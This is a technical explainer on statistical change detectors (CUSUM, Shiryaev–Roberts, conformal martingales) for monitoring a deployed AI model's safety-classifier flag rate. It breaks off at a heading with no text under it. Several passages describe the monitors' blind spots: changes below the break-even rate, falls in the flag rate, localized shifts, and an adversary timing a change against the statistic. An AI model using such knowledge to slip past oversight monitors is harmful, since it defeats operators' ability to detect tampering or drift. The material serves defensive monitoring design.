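# Choosing alternative hypothesis classes for sequential change detection in AI runtime monitoring

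## How a change monitor works and where the alternative enters

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with detecting changes in a process while its data are still coming in. After each observation, a detector either raises an alarm or waits for the next one. The subject grew out of factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control charts of the 1920s judged each new sample on its own. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up evidence across samples, which finds small changes much sooner. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, list later uses, including epidemic surveillance and intrusion detection in computer networks. The same methods suit a deployed AI system, whose outputs can shift because its users change, the provider updates the model without announcing it, or somebody tampers with it.

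The designer of a change monitor has to describe how the data look while nothing is wrong and how they might look after a change. Statisticians call the second description the alternative. It strongly affects how long the monitor takes to detect a real change but, if the threshold is set properly, not whether the monitor stays within its false-alarm budget.

### A stream of flags

For example, an operator might run a safety classifier on every response from a deployed model. The classifier flags 2% of responses, and the operator accepts that rate as normal but wants to know when it rises. Each response yields a 1 if the classifier flags it and a 0 if not, giving a sequence X₁, X₂, and so on. The distribution of this data may change at an unknown time k, called the change point. X₁ to Xₖ follow the old distribution, and everything from Xₖ₊₁ onwards follows a new one. If the distribution never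 changes, k is infinite.

The baseline class, or null, is the set of distributions the data may follow while nothing is wrong. The alternative class is the set of post-change distributions that the designer wants the monitor to detect. A hypothesis is simple if it contains one distribution and composite if it contains more (Ramdas and Wang, 2025, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*). "The flag rate is exactly 2%" is a simple baseline, and "the flag rate is at most 2%" is a composite one. "The rate jumps to 10%" is a simple alternative, and "the rate goes anywhere above 2%" is a composite one. Operators seldom know what a change will look like, so the distribution in a simple alternative is usually a stand-in for the unknown one. It can represent either a particular anomaly or the smallest change worth detecting (Wang and Xie, 2022, *Sequential change-point detection*).

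The simple case shows the machinery best: a baseline of 2% and an alternative of 10%.

### Two recursions and ten responses

The likelihood ratio L measures how much more probable an observation is under the alternative than under the baseline. A flagged response has L = 0.10/0.02 = 5, and an unflagged one has L = 0.90/0.98, about 0.918. On a log scale, a flagged response adds 1.609 and an unflagged one subtracts 0.085, so it takes almost nineteen unflagged responses to offset one flagged response.

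While the true rate is 2%, these log scores average −0.051 per response. At 10% they average +0.084. A running total therefore drifts down before the change and up after it, and Page's method watches for the turn. If the operator knew the change point, adding up the log scores from there on would be enough. Since nobody knows it, the CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic uses whichever candidate change point gives the largest total. A one-line recursion does this:

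Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log Lₙ), with W₀ = 0.

The monitor searches for the start of a change by resetting its total to zero whenever the total falls below zero. A negative total means that the recent data favour the baseline, so any change still to be found must start later.

The Shiryaev–Roberts (SR) statistic adds up the likelihood ratios over all candidate change points, where CUSUM takes the largest:

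Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × Lₙ, with R₀ = 0.

The "1 +" adds a new candidate change point at every response. Both recursions use only the previous value and the newest observation, so memory and computation per response don't grow over time.

The example below applies both to ten responses and raises an alarm when the statistic reaches 100 on the likelihood ratio scale. CUSUM is in logs, so its threshold is ln 100, or about 4.61.

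| Response | Flagged | CUSUM | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 | 0.92 |
| 2 | no | 0 | 1.76 |
| 3 | yes | 1.61 | 13.8 |
| 4 | no | 1.52 | 13.6 |
| 5 | no | 1.44 | 13.4 |
| 6 | no | 1.35 | 13.2 |
| 7 | yes | 2.96 | 71.2 |
| 8 | yes | 4.57 | 361 |
| 9 | no | 4.49 | 332 |
| 10 | yes | 6.10 | 1,666 |

The first two responses are clean, so CUSUM stays at its minimum. The first flag raises it to 1.61, the next three clean responses lower it slightly, and two consecutive flags raise it to 4.57, just below the threshold. CUSUM crosses at response 10, after SR crossed at response 8.

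With a shared threshold, SR never raises an alarm later than CUSUM, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. This comparison slightly favors SR, since CUSUM could use a lower threshold and still raise no more false alarms than SR. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work in sequential analysis, reports that when both have the same false-alarm frequency, CUSUM has the shorter delay if the change comes early and SR if it comes late.

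### Measuring false alarms and delay

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length (ARL), the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. With T for the time of the alarm, ARL = E∞[T], where the subscript says that the change never comes. An operator who sets an ARL of 100,000 accepts one false alarm per 100,000 responses or so. (The threshold of 100 in the table promises only an ARL of at least 100, which is hopeless in practice but keeps the example short.)

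An operator could instead cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm, over an unlimited run, at some small α. This is stricter than an ARL target, which allows a false alarm to be certain eventually, but detection gets slower the longer the monitor has been running. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that this slowdown is unavoidable and that, for any detector under such a cap, the expected delay is at least of the order of log(k/α) for some late change points k. Under an ARL constraint, the worst-case delay need not depend on k, which is why monitors meant to run indefinitely mostly use the ARL.

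Detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. It depends on when the change occurs and on random variation in the data just before it, so theorists study the worst case, which has two standard definitions.

Lorden's criterion is the largest value of Eₖ[(T − k)⁺ | X₁, …, Xₖ] over all change points k and all possible data X₁, …, Xₖ before the change. The plus sign means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. Pollak's criterion is the largest value of Eₖ[T − k | T > k] over all k, so it still takes the worst change point but averages over the earlier data, given that no alarm has yet sounded. Pollak's figure is never larger than Lorden's.

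Veeravalli and Banerjee relay George Moustakides's interpretation of Lorden's and Pollak's criteria, which helps in choosing between them. In this interpretation, an adversary picks the moment of the change to make the detection delay as long as possible. An adversary who can watch the data gives Lorden's criterion, and one who knows only how the detector performs in general gives Pollak's. Lorden's is therefore the natural choice for tampering by someone who can see the traffic, whereas there is no reason to expect a provider's routine update to coincide with a low point of the statistic.

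Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal in Lorden's sense at every ARL, provided the designer knows both distributions. Pollak's problem stayed open much longer. In *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, Tajer (2026) characterizes the exact minimum delay at any finite ARL and constructs rules that come arbitrarily close to it. These rules are variants of SR that replace the constant "1" and the constant threshold with values that vary over time. In one model with yes-or-no observations, Tajer proves that the optimum is strictly better than any SR rule with a constant threshold, even one with the best starting value.

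For CUSUM and SR started at zero, the worst case under both criteria is a change at the first observation, because both statistics are then at their lowest and furthest from the alarm threshold. A simulation can therefore estimate worst-case delay just by feeding the monitor post-change data from the start.

### Why an alarm at 1/α keeps the ARL at 1/α or more

The false-alarm guarantee has a short proof, and the proof shows exactly where the alternative matters. It needs three definitions.

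An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one under every member of the baseline class, so large values are evidence against the baseline. The likelihood ratio of a single response is an e-value. At a flag rate of 2%, its mean is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1. Ramdas and Wang explain e-values as bets. A sceptic who doubts the 2% figure pays one unit for a contract that returns 5 if the classifier flags the next response and 0.918 if it does not. If the rate is 2%, the sceptic expects no profit. If the sceptic keeps getting richer over repeated bets, that is evidence against the 2% figure.

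An e-process is a running statistic that is an e-value at every stopping time. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only the data so far. If the sceptic reinvests all winnings in the next contract, their wealth is an e-process, equal to the product of the likelihood ratios to date.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) introduced the e-detector, a running nonnegative statistic M that satisfies E[M at τ] ≤ E[τ] under the baseline for any stopping time τ. This bound grows by one with each observation, whereas the bound for an e-process stays at one.

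SR is an e-detector. Suppose the sceptic opens a fresh one-unit bet at every response and lets all of them ride. The bet from response j is worth Lⱼ × … × Lₙ by response n, and the total holding is exactly Rₙ. By time τ the sceptic has paid in τ units. Whether the sceptic is still playing at response j depends only on earlier data, so each unit, at the moment it goes in, has an expected final value of at most one. Summing over the bets gives

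E[R at τ] ≤ P(τ ≥ 1) + P(τ ≥ 2) + … = E[τ].

CUSUM on the likelihood-ratio scale is the largest of these same bets, which cannot exceed their sum, so it is an e-detector too.

Now let T be the first time that M reaches 1/α. If there is a positive chance under the baseline that this never happens, the ARL is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise M is at least 1/α when the alarm sounds, and so

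1/α ≤ E[M at T] ≤ E[T] = ARL.

That is the whole argument. It holds for any α and does not rely on large samples.

An e-detector guarantees more than a long average time to a false alarm. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t × α. With 1/α = 100,000, the risk of a false alarm in the first thousand responses is at most 1%. Meeting an ARL target alone does not guarantee this bound. The paper's counterexample is a rule that flips a coin and sounds the alarm at time 1 on heads and at time 7 on tails. Its ARL is 4, but it raises a false alarm at time 1 half the time, whereas an e-detector with the same ARL target would do so at most a quarter of the time.

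A small change to the sum produces the stricter guarantee about ever raising a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) compares the two versions. For the ARL guarantee, every bet starts with one unit. For the stricter guarantee, the bet opened at time s starts with a stake that shrinks slightly faster than 1/s, so that the stakes never total more than one unit. Because later bets start with smaller stakes, a bet opened at time s needs about log(s) of extra evidence to raise an alarm, which is why the detection delay grows with the age of the monitor.

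The proof does not depend on the alternative. If any rate q replaces 10%, the mean of the likelihood ratio at a true rate of 2% is 0.02 × (q/0.02) + 0.98 × ((1 − q)/0.98) = q + (1 − q) = 1, so the guarantee holds even if q is poorly chosen. In this example, it also holds for a composite baseline in which the true rate p can be anything up to 2%, because the mean of the 10% likelihood ratio is 0.918 + 4.08p, which is then at most one. The rate can even change from response to response, as long as the chance of a flag, given everything so far, never exceeds 2%. An operator who has only an estimate of the 2%, or whose flags arrive in bursts from the same user, has a harder problem, which concerns the baseline.

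### The law that ties delay to the alternative

For a large ARL, the shortest worst-case delay that any detector can achieve is approximately

delay ≈ log(ARL) / KL.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change. For a rise in the flag rate from p to q, it equals q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). A rise from 2% to 10% gives the 0.084 found earlier. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026), a study of monitors that read a language model's output token by token, gives the intuition for the delay. Each observation after the change supplies KL units of evidence on average, and an alarm needs log(ARL) units to stay within the false-alarm budget, so the delay is log(ARL) divided by KL.

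With an ARL of 100,000, whose logarithm is 11.5, detecting a rise to 10% takes about 137 responses, a rise to 4% about 1,450, and a rise to 3% about 5,200. The false-alarm budget matters far less, since making the ARL a hundred times longer adds only 40% to each delay. The law is first-order, meaning that the ratio of the true delay to the formula's value tends to one as the ARL grows, so it is better for comparing designs than for predicting an exact response time.

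Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove the lower bound for any baseline class. Their proof divides time into blocks of f observations. In at least one block, the chance of a false alarm, given no earlier alarm, must be at most f/ARL, because otherwise alarms would come too often for the ARL to be as long as it is. If the change happens at the start of that block, an alarm within the block becomes likely only if the likelihood ratio grows to about ARL/f, which means that the log scores add up to roughly log(ARL). They accumulate at a rate of KL per observation, so f must be at least about log(ARL)/KL.

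When the baseline is composite, the KL in the formula is the divergence from the post-change distribution to the nearest baseline member. That member is the hardest to rule out, and evidence that rules it out also rules out the others. For the baseline "at most 2%", the nearest member is 2% itself, so the numbers above don't change.

CUSUM and SR both reach the bound to first order, but only if the actual change matches the one in the numerator of the likelihood ratio. More generally, Itkin shows that a CUSUM using some other score has a delay of about log(ARL)/I, where I is the rate at which evidence accumulates under that score. I equals KL only if the score is a rescaled and shifted log-likelihood ratio, and is smaller for every other score.

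In the flag example, choosing too high a rate as the alternative can do much more harm than choosing one that is too low. If the designer chose 4% and the rate actually jumps to 10%, the statistic gains 0.051 per response instead of the 0.084 it would gain with the correct alternative. The delay rises from 137 responses to about 227, which is tolerable. If the designer chose 10% and the rate rises to 4%, the average log score is −0.017. The CUSUM still drifts downwards, as it did before the change, even though the rate of flags has doubled, so an alarm requires a chance cluster of flags. The break-even point for this monitor is a flag rate of about 5%. Below that, delay grows as a power of the ARL instead of its logarithm.

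### Uniform, localized and structured alternatives

Most operators cannot specify a single post-change distribution, so they have to choose a class of distributions. The classes in use differ mainly in what they assume about the change.

A uniform alternative covers all changes of a kind evenly, whatever their size, place or direction. The name does not refer to the uniform distribution. For the flag stream, the uniform alternative would be "the rate moves to any other value, up or down". No single likelihood ratio serves such a class, so the monitor has to average many of them or use the best-fitting one. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, shows how broad the class can be when observations are independent and the detector must control early false alarms as well as the ARL. One detector can achieve a delay proportional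 to log(ARL) against every member of the class exactly when there is a countable list of events, each about a finite block of observations, such that every alternative makes at least one event on the list more probable than any baseline distribution does. For flags, two events are enough: "the classifier flags the response" covers every rise, and "the classifier does not flag it" covers every fall. This condition allows broad classes, but the constant in front of log(ARL) differs for each alternative and grows without limit as the new rate approaches 2%. Wang and Xie note that as the class grows, the detector either takes more computation or performs worse.

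A localized alternative is one in which the change affects only part of the traffic or lasts only a short time. If 5% of the traffic is in Portuguese and an update raises the flag rate to 10% there and nowhere else, the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.4%. A monitor of the pooled stream, even one tuned to exactly 2.4%, needs about 30,000 responses to detect the change at an ARL of 100,000. A monitor of only the Portuguese responses needs 137 of them, which arrive within about 2,700 responses overall. That is about eleven times faster, but this monitor would miss a change confined to Turkish. Short-lived changes raise another difficulty, because under the standard criteria an alarm counts as a detection however late it comes. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) notes that these criteria may be the wrong ones when an alarm has little value after the change has ended,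 and focuses instead on reliably detecting the change while it lasts.

A structured alternative is a class that the designer has narrowed using knowledge of the change, such as its direction, shape or effect on harm. If a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training) is spreading through an online forum, the flag rate will probably climb over several days, and the designer can build a monitor to detect that ramp. Even the plain CUSUM in the table has some structure, since it responds only to rises in the flag rate. If the classifier broke and stopped flagging anything, every log score would be −0.085, and the CUSUM would stay at zero and never detect the change.

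A "localized" change, meaning one confined to part of the traffic, is different from a "local alternative" in statistics. A local alternative is usually one close to the null, often a sequence of alternatives that approaches it as the sample grows, which theorists use to study how tests behave when the difference is barely detectable. Ramdas separates limits on power against such alternatives from the question of which fixed alternatives a detector can cover. A flag rate of 2.1% across all traffic is a local alternative in the statistical sense but is not localized. A jump to 50% in Portuguese responses alone is localized, and the rate within those responses is far from the null.

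## Setting the baseline and the false-alarm budget

All of these alternatives are departures from a flag rate of exactly 2%, but real traffic seldom holds a rate that steady. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of responses at night and 3% during the day, for an average of 2%. If the operator sets the baseline at 2%, every morning counts as a change. While the rate is 3%, the log scores of a CUSUM tuned to a rise to 4% average +0.0008 per response. Over 25,000 daytime responses the total climbs by about 20, which is enough to cross even a threshold of 100,000, or 11.5 on the log scale. This monitor will go off on most days, and strictly speaking none of those alarms is false, because the daytime rate really is above the baseline.

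The designer has to define the baseline class before the alternative, because any ordinary fluctuation left out of the baseline falls into the alternative, even if nobody wants an alarm for it. A wider baseline leaves out fewer fluctuations, but the monitor can't detect a change that stays inside it and takes longer to detect one that ends just outside. Some designers deliberately add a tolerance margin to keep harmless changes inside the baseline. How wide the baseline needs to be depends on what the operator knows about normal traffic.

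### Known, bounded and estimated rates

A known flag rate is the easiest baseline, but it rarely exists outside textbooks. An operator might come close to one by replaying a fixed set of prompts to a frozen model whose flag rate has been measured over millions of runs. The flag rate on live traffic is not known that precisely.

A baseline stated as an upper bound requires much less detail. For example, "the flag rate is at most 3% at any hour" allows for a day-night cycle without describing it. Shin and colleagues apply this kind of baseline to the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. Their baseline is that the team's average score difference is at most −1 point, and they look for a rise above +1. They assume only that no single difference exceeds 80 points, so they did not need to model how scores vary from game to game or season to season. With an ARL of 1,000 games, their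 e-detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

The bound does slow detection down, because the KL divergence in the delay formula now runs from the top of the baseline. These are the delays, in responses, that log(ARL)/KL gives at an ARL of 100,000:

| Baseline | Rise to 10% | Rise to 4% | Rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 2% | 137 | 1,450 | 5,200 |
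| at most 2.3% | 158 | 2,200 | 11,600 |
| at most 3% | 217 | 7,400 | inside the baseline |

Most operators will estimate the baseline rate from reference data. With 10,000 clean responses, the standard error of a 2% estimate is 0.14 percentage points, so the true rate could be 2.3%. If a CUSUM tuned to 10% has a threshold that gives an ARL of 100,000 at 2%, its ARL at 2.3% is only about 40,000. A cautious operator can use the upper end of the confidence interval as a bound, which gives the middle row of the table. Large jumps then take hardly any longer to detect, but a rise to 3% takes more than twice as long. Collecting more reference data is usually the better fix, since a million responses reduce the standard error to 0.014 points.

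Some operators have no clean reference period. For them, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* describes a detector that needs no dividing line between normal and abnormal rates. For every candidate rate, the detector keeps a Shiryaev–Roberts sum of bets against that rate, and its statistic is the smallest of these sums. An alarm therefore means that no single constant rate fits the data any more. The detector works for both rises and falls, but in its basic form it assumes that the rate stays at some constant value until the change, so the day-night cycle would trigger an alarm.

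### Unknown but exchangeable data

An even weaker assumption is that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them is equally probable and their order therefore carries no information. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, for example. The operator does not need to know anything about that distribution, and the observations can be numbers, texts or images. Conformal test martingales monitor this assumption in three steps, which *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail.

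The monitor begins by giving each observation a score, such as the classifier's raw risk estimate for a response. It then turns the score into a p-value by ranking it among all the scores so far:

pₙ = (number of scores below sₙ + θₙ × number of scores equal to sₙ) / n.

Here sₙ is the newest score, the count of equal scores includes sₙ, and θₙ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the thousandth response scores higher than all but ten of the earlier ones, its p-value is just under 0.99. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

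In the last step, the monitor bets that the p-values are not uniform. It uses a betting function f that is nonnegative on [0, 1] and integrates to one. After each observation, the monitor multiplies its capital by f(pₙ). The bet is fair under the baseline, so the capital is an e-process. For example, f(p) = ½ + p multiplies the capital by 1.4 at a p-value of 0.9 and by 0.6 at 0.1.

The betting function f specifies the alternative hypothesis. Since f integrates to one, it is a probability density, and the uniform density equals one everywhere, so f(pₙ) is the likelihood ratio of p-values with density f to uniform p-values. Choosing f(p) = ½ + p amounts to predicting that scores will rise. If they spread out in both directions instead, the p-values cluster near 0 and 1 but still average ½. The average log of the bet is then negative, so the monitor loses capital even though the scores have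 changed.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, use this bet in a counterexample. In their example, the change pushes the data towards the middle of the range, and the delays of conformal CUSUM and SR then grow at least as fast as the square root of the ARL, instead of its logarithm.

The choice of score also narrows the alternative. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then applied them to red ones. With a CUSUM threshold of 10,000, a random forest's signed prediction error gave a median delay of 68 wines, compared with 221 for the same model's absolute error. Using the distance from each wine to its nearest neighbour in the training data as the score reduced the median delay to 29. But that score doesn't use the quality labels, so it would raise an alarm just as fast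 for a change in the wines that didn't make the predictions worse.

Conformal monitors have a few weaknesses. The bets may depend only on earlier p-values, a restriction that *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains makes nontrivial betting possible. Capital also shrinks during periods without a change. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median capital after a million uneventful observations was 10 to the power −1,720, and a monitor that waits for that same capital to reach 100 must first recover the loss. The ranks also adapt to a change, because post-change scores join the comparison pool. In one of the wine runs, the capital stopped growing about 900 observations after the change because the pool then held enough red wines that new ones no longer ranked as unusual.

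Bhattacharyya and Ramdas address the lost capital by opening a new bet at every possible change point, as SR does. In their simulations under a 5% cap on false alarms, this cut the delay by a factor of about 350 for the changes that came latest. Their monitor can also learn its alternative by checking which p-values were common in the last short block of data, moving those to the top of the ranking, and betting on high ranks. For late changes, the delay then approaches log(ARL)/KL for any pair of distributions with a positive, finite KL divergence. However, the algorithm as written updates about 50 million products at the ten-thousandth observation alone, and this number grows with the square of the elapsed time.

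### How many false alarms to allow

An ARL means little to an operator until it is converted into a number of false alarms. At 50,000 responses a day, or 1.5 million a month, an ARL of 100,000 gives about 15 false alarms a month if the monitor restarts after each one. Few teams will keep investigating that many for long. To average one false alarm a month, the monitor needs an ARL of 1.5 million, and to average one a year, it needs about 18 million.

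Capping the probability of ever raising a false alarm is the stricter choice, and it makes the delay grow with the logarithm of the time of the change. The table gives first-order delays from a baseline of exactly 2%, for ARL targets and for a 1% cap, with the shrinking stakes that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use.

| False-alarm budget | Rise to 10% | Rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 a month | 137 | 5,200 |
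| one a month | 169 | 6,400 |
| one a year | 198 | 7,500 |
| 1% chance ever, change after a month | 286 | 10,900 |
| 1% chance ever, change after ten years | 350 | 13,300 |

Going from 15 false alarms a month to one a year delays the detection of a jump to 10% by 61 responses, which is less than two minutes of traffic. It delays the detection of a rise to 3% by a little over an hour. An operator who accepts frequent false alarms therefore gains very little speed. The cap adds more delay, though not excessively, and it makes sense when a single false alarm would do serious damage, for instance by taking a product offline automatically. When a person looks at each alarm first, an ARL target is normally enough.

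A monitor that averages one false alarm a month will raise them at irregular intervals. Vovk and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs of a conformal Shiryaev–Roberts monitor with a threshold of one million. The mean time to a false alarm was 1.125 million observations, but the median was 781,000, and a quarter of the runs had a false alarm before 320,000.

The operator also has to decide what to count. If the ARL is measured in responses, doubling the traffic doubles the number of false alarms a month. Ramdas generalizes the e-detector guarantee to any "clock" that never runs backwards, so the budget can grow with the number of responses the classifier scores instead of calendar time. That suits an operator who samples a varying share of the traffic.

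### Universal and simulated thresholds

The threshold of 1/α needs no simulation, but it is higher than necessary, modestly for SR and much more for CUSUM. In the flag example with a 10% alternative, standard approximations for large thresholds give SR an ARL of about 1.7 times the threshold, because the statistic usually jumps well past the threshold when it crosses. They give CUSUM an ARL of about 35 times the threshold, so a CUSUM with a threshold of 100,000 has an ARL of roughly 3.5 million. A threshold of about 2,900 would have met the target ARL of 100,000 and shortened the detection delay of 137 responses by about 42.

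The gap can be much wider. Vovk and colleagues wanted a conformal CUSUM with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in a million observations. The general e-detector bound gives a threshold of 100 million, but their simulations showed that 400,000 is enough. Shin and colleagues give the extreme case of bets that never change value. SR then equals the number of observations, so it reaches a threshold of c after c observations. CUSUM stays at 1 forever, so its ARL is infinite for any threshold above 1.

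A simulated threshold is only as good as the baseline that goes into the simulation. Shin and colleagues point out that a designer needs a known, stationary baseline or plenty of good reference data, and that without them even a valid threshold is hard to compute. When the baseline is only an upper bound on a drifting rate, they recommend SR at 1/α over CUSUM. That seems right for live traffic. For fixed prompts sent to a frozen model, simulating a CUSUM threshold is worth the effort. (The 1/α guarantee doesn't extend to the generalized likelihood ratio, which picks its alternative after seeing the data.)

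Vovk and colleagues found that a naive program for the SR statistic breaks down shortly before the 200,000th observation, when the underlying capital becomes too small for the computer to represent. The recursive formula, with occasional rescaling, avoids this.

### Clustered flags and daily cycles

The 1/α guarantee for the flag monitor requires that the chance of a flag, given everything so far, never exceeds 2%. Suppose the overall rate is still 2%, but after a flagged response the chance that the next one is flagged is 30%, because users who trip the classifier tend to try again. Five flags in a row raise the CUSUM from zero to above its simulated threshold of 2,900. Such a run occurs about once in 300 million responses if flags are independent, but about once in 9,000 if they cluster this way. Including the other ways to reach the threshold, clustering reduces the ARL from 100,000 to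 between 3,000 and 4,000. Even with the universal threshold of 100,000, the ARL is still below 20,000.

Daily cycles affect this monitor less, but they still push it over the operator's budget of one false alarm every two days. If the rate alternates between 1% and 3%, the CUSUM tuned to 10% raises about three false alarms a day, nearly all in the daytime.

The remedy is to put the pattern into the baseline. For a daily cycle, the designer can replace the 2% in the likelihood ratio with the normal rate for that hour, and the ratio still averages one under the baseline. For clustered flags, the designer can use the chance of a flag given the previous response, or count each user only once a day. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* includes a detector for this kind of clustering. It models the flags as a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of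 a flag depends only on whether the last response was flagged, and it doesn't require the probabilities in advance. An operator who simulates the threshold should replay whole days of reference traffic, because drawing single responses at random destroys both patterns.

Daily cycles affect conformal monitors too, because they make the order of the data informative. Vovk and colleagues suggest randomly shuffling observations in batches before feeding them to the monitor. A batch would have to span a full day to hide a daily cycle, so the alarm could come up to a day late. That delay may be fine for slow drift, but it makes the monitor a poor defence against tampering.

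### Changes that no monitor can reliably detect

For some pairs of baseline and alternative, no monitor works, whatever statistic it uses. Several results from 2026 identify these pairs for independent observations, mostly in the simpler setting of a sequential test, where the data follow one distribution throughout. The test should have probability at most α of ever wrongly rejecting the baseline, and probability 1 of eventually rejecting it if the distribution lies outside the baseline.

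*Power-one sequential tests for P against P^c* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves that no sequential test can have power one, meaning certainty of eventually rejecting the baseline, when the alternative is at zero KL divergence from the baseline. For example, suppose the baseline is every rate strictly below 2% and the alternative is exactly 2%. The baseline contains rates arbitrarily close to 2%, so no amount of data can rule them all out. Any test that keeps its false-alarm probability at or below α therefore also rejects with probability at most α when the true rate is 2%.

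They also prove that if the baseline is weakly compact, a single test is certain to catch every distribution outside it. Weak compactness means, roughly, that the baseline contains its own limits and that no sequence of its members moves probability off towards infinity. The baseline "at most 2%" is weakly compact. So is the set of all distributions between 0 and 1 with a mean of at most 0.5, an example from *The optimal betting wealth growth rate* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) that would suit a bounded harm score. An operator with a baseline like this can eventually detect every alternative without listing them, although the choice of alternative still determines how soon.

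The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one counterexample, each baseline distribution puts half its probability on exactly 0 and half on 1/k, for some unknown whole number k, and the alternative always gives 0. For large k the two look almost identical on a plot, and the baseline class is not weakly compact because it doesn't contain its limit as k grows, which is the distribution that always gives 0. A test that waits for m exact zeros in a row can still separate them, because under the baseline the first m observations are all 0 with probability only 2 to the power −m.

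Sometimes the monitor has to look at several observations together. Suppose that under the baseline a model always gives the same score on a repeated prompt, but the operator doesn't know which score and wants to detect any variation. A single response can't reveal variation, because any score that can occur could also be the constant one. Ramdas shows that pairs are enough. Two responses with different scores are impossible under the baseline and have positive probability under every alternative.

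Change detection adds a difficulty when the baseline is "some constant rate, value unknown", because the new rate is also an acceptable baseline. If the rate changes after T responses, only those first T responses distinguish the stream from one that always had the new rate, and watching for longer doesn't add to them. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, under a cap on false alarms, no detector is certain to catch such a change if every outcome possible after the change was also possible before it. The detector needs a long clean record from before the change, which an operator who switches it on just after a silent model update doesn't have.

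## Tuning a monitor to one size of change

A rise in the flag rate from 2% to 3% is detectable, but a CUSUM tuned to 10% can take more than ten times as long to detect it as one tuned to 3%. Both monitors receive the same flags and have the same false-alarm budget, and they differ only in the post-change rate the designer assumed.

### The break-even rate

Suppose the baseline rate is p₀, the designer assumes a rise to p₁, and the rate actually moves to q. The average log score per response, known as the drift, is then

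d(q) = q × log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − q) × log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

For a baseline of 2% and an assumed rate of 10%, this is 1.695q − 0.085, which crosses zero at the break-even rate mentioned earlier, q = 5.03%.

A similar formula holds for any kind of data. The log score compares the assumed distribution with the baseline, and it equals the log-likelihood ratio of the true distribution to the baseline minus that of the true distribution to the assumed one. Averaging both terms over data from the true distribution gives

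drift = KL(true, baseline) − KL(true, assumed).

*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) states that, for independent observations, evidence builds up only if the true distribution is closer in KL divergence to the assumed alternative than to the baseline. The drift is the divergence from the baseline minus the divergence from the alternative. It is 0.0267 − 0.0102 = +0.0165 at a true rate of 6% and 0.0022 − 0.0365 = −0.0343 at 3%, so evidence builds up at 6% but not at 3%.

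The designer can work out the break-even rate before collecting any data, because it depends only on p₀ and p₁. With a 2% baseline, the break-even rate is 2.5% for an assumed rate of 3%, 3.3% for 5%, 8.1% for 20% and 17% for 50%. For normally distributed data with a shift in the mean, the break-even point is half the assumed shift. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives half the shift as the standard choice of "reference value", the quality-control name for the break-even point.

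If the flag rate fluctuates after the change, the CUSUM statistic's drift depends on the average rate. For example, a rate that alternates between 2% and 8% averages 5%, and a CUSUM tuned to 10% does not rise steadily toward its alarm threshold. *Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection for Seismic Tremors* (2019) applies the same averaging to tremor signals, whose strength varies over time.

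### Delays above and below break-even

A threshold of log(10,000) = 9.21 guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000. For an internal tool that produces 330 responses a day, this means at most about one false alarm a month on average.

Above break-even, the delay is roughly 9.21 divided by the drift. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (Wu and Yang, 2016) proves that this is an upper bound to first order. In the paper's example, two uncorrelated measurements become correlated at 0.5, and modest errors in the assumed correlation add little delay. By the paper's formula, assuming 0.4 lengthens the delay by 7%, and assuming 0.3 lengthens it by 27%.

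Below break-even, the formula doesn't apply because the drift is negative. Many published delay bounds exclude this case. For example, *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026), which runs a CUSUM on the errors of an unsupervised model, assumes a positive drift after the change. With negative drift, CUSUM's expected delay is still finite, because a new test starts each time the statistic leaves zero, and one of these tests eventually reaches 9.21. Wu and Yang conclude that the expected delay is infinite, but their argument only works for a single test with a fixed starting point. At a true rate of 3%, such a test has less than one chance in 200 of ever reaching 9.21.

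The wait for that success resembles the wait for a false alarm, so it grows as a power of the threshold on the likelihood-ratio scale. The exponent r is the nonzero solution of

q × 5ʳ + (1 − q) × 0.918ʳ = 1.

At the baseline rate of 2%, r is 1, so the ARL grows in proportion to the threshold. The value of r falls to 0.59 at a true rate of 3%, 0.27 at 4% and zero at break-even. If the operator makes the ARL a hundred times longer, the delay at 3% therefore becomes about fifteen times longer. A continuous approximation, which treats the CUSUM as moving smoothly instead of in jumps, gives a delay at 3% of (e^(9.21r) − 1 − 9.21r)/(r × 0.0343), or about 11,000 responses.

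### Exact delays

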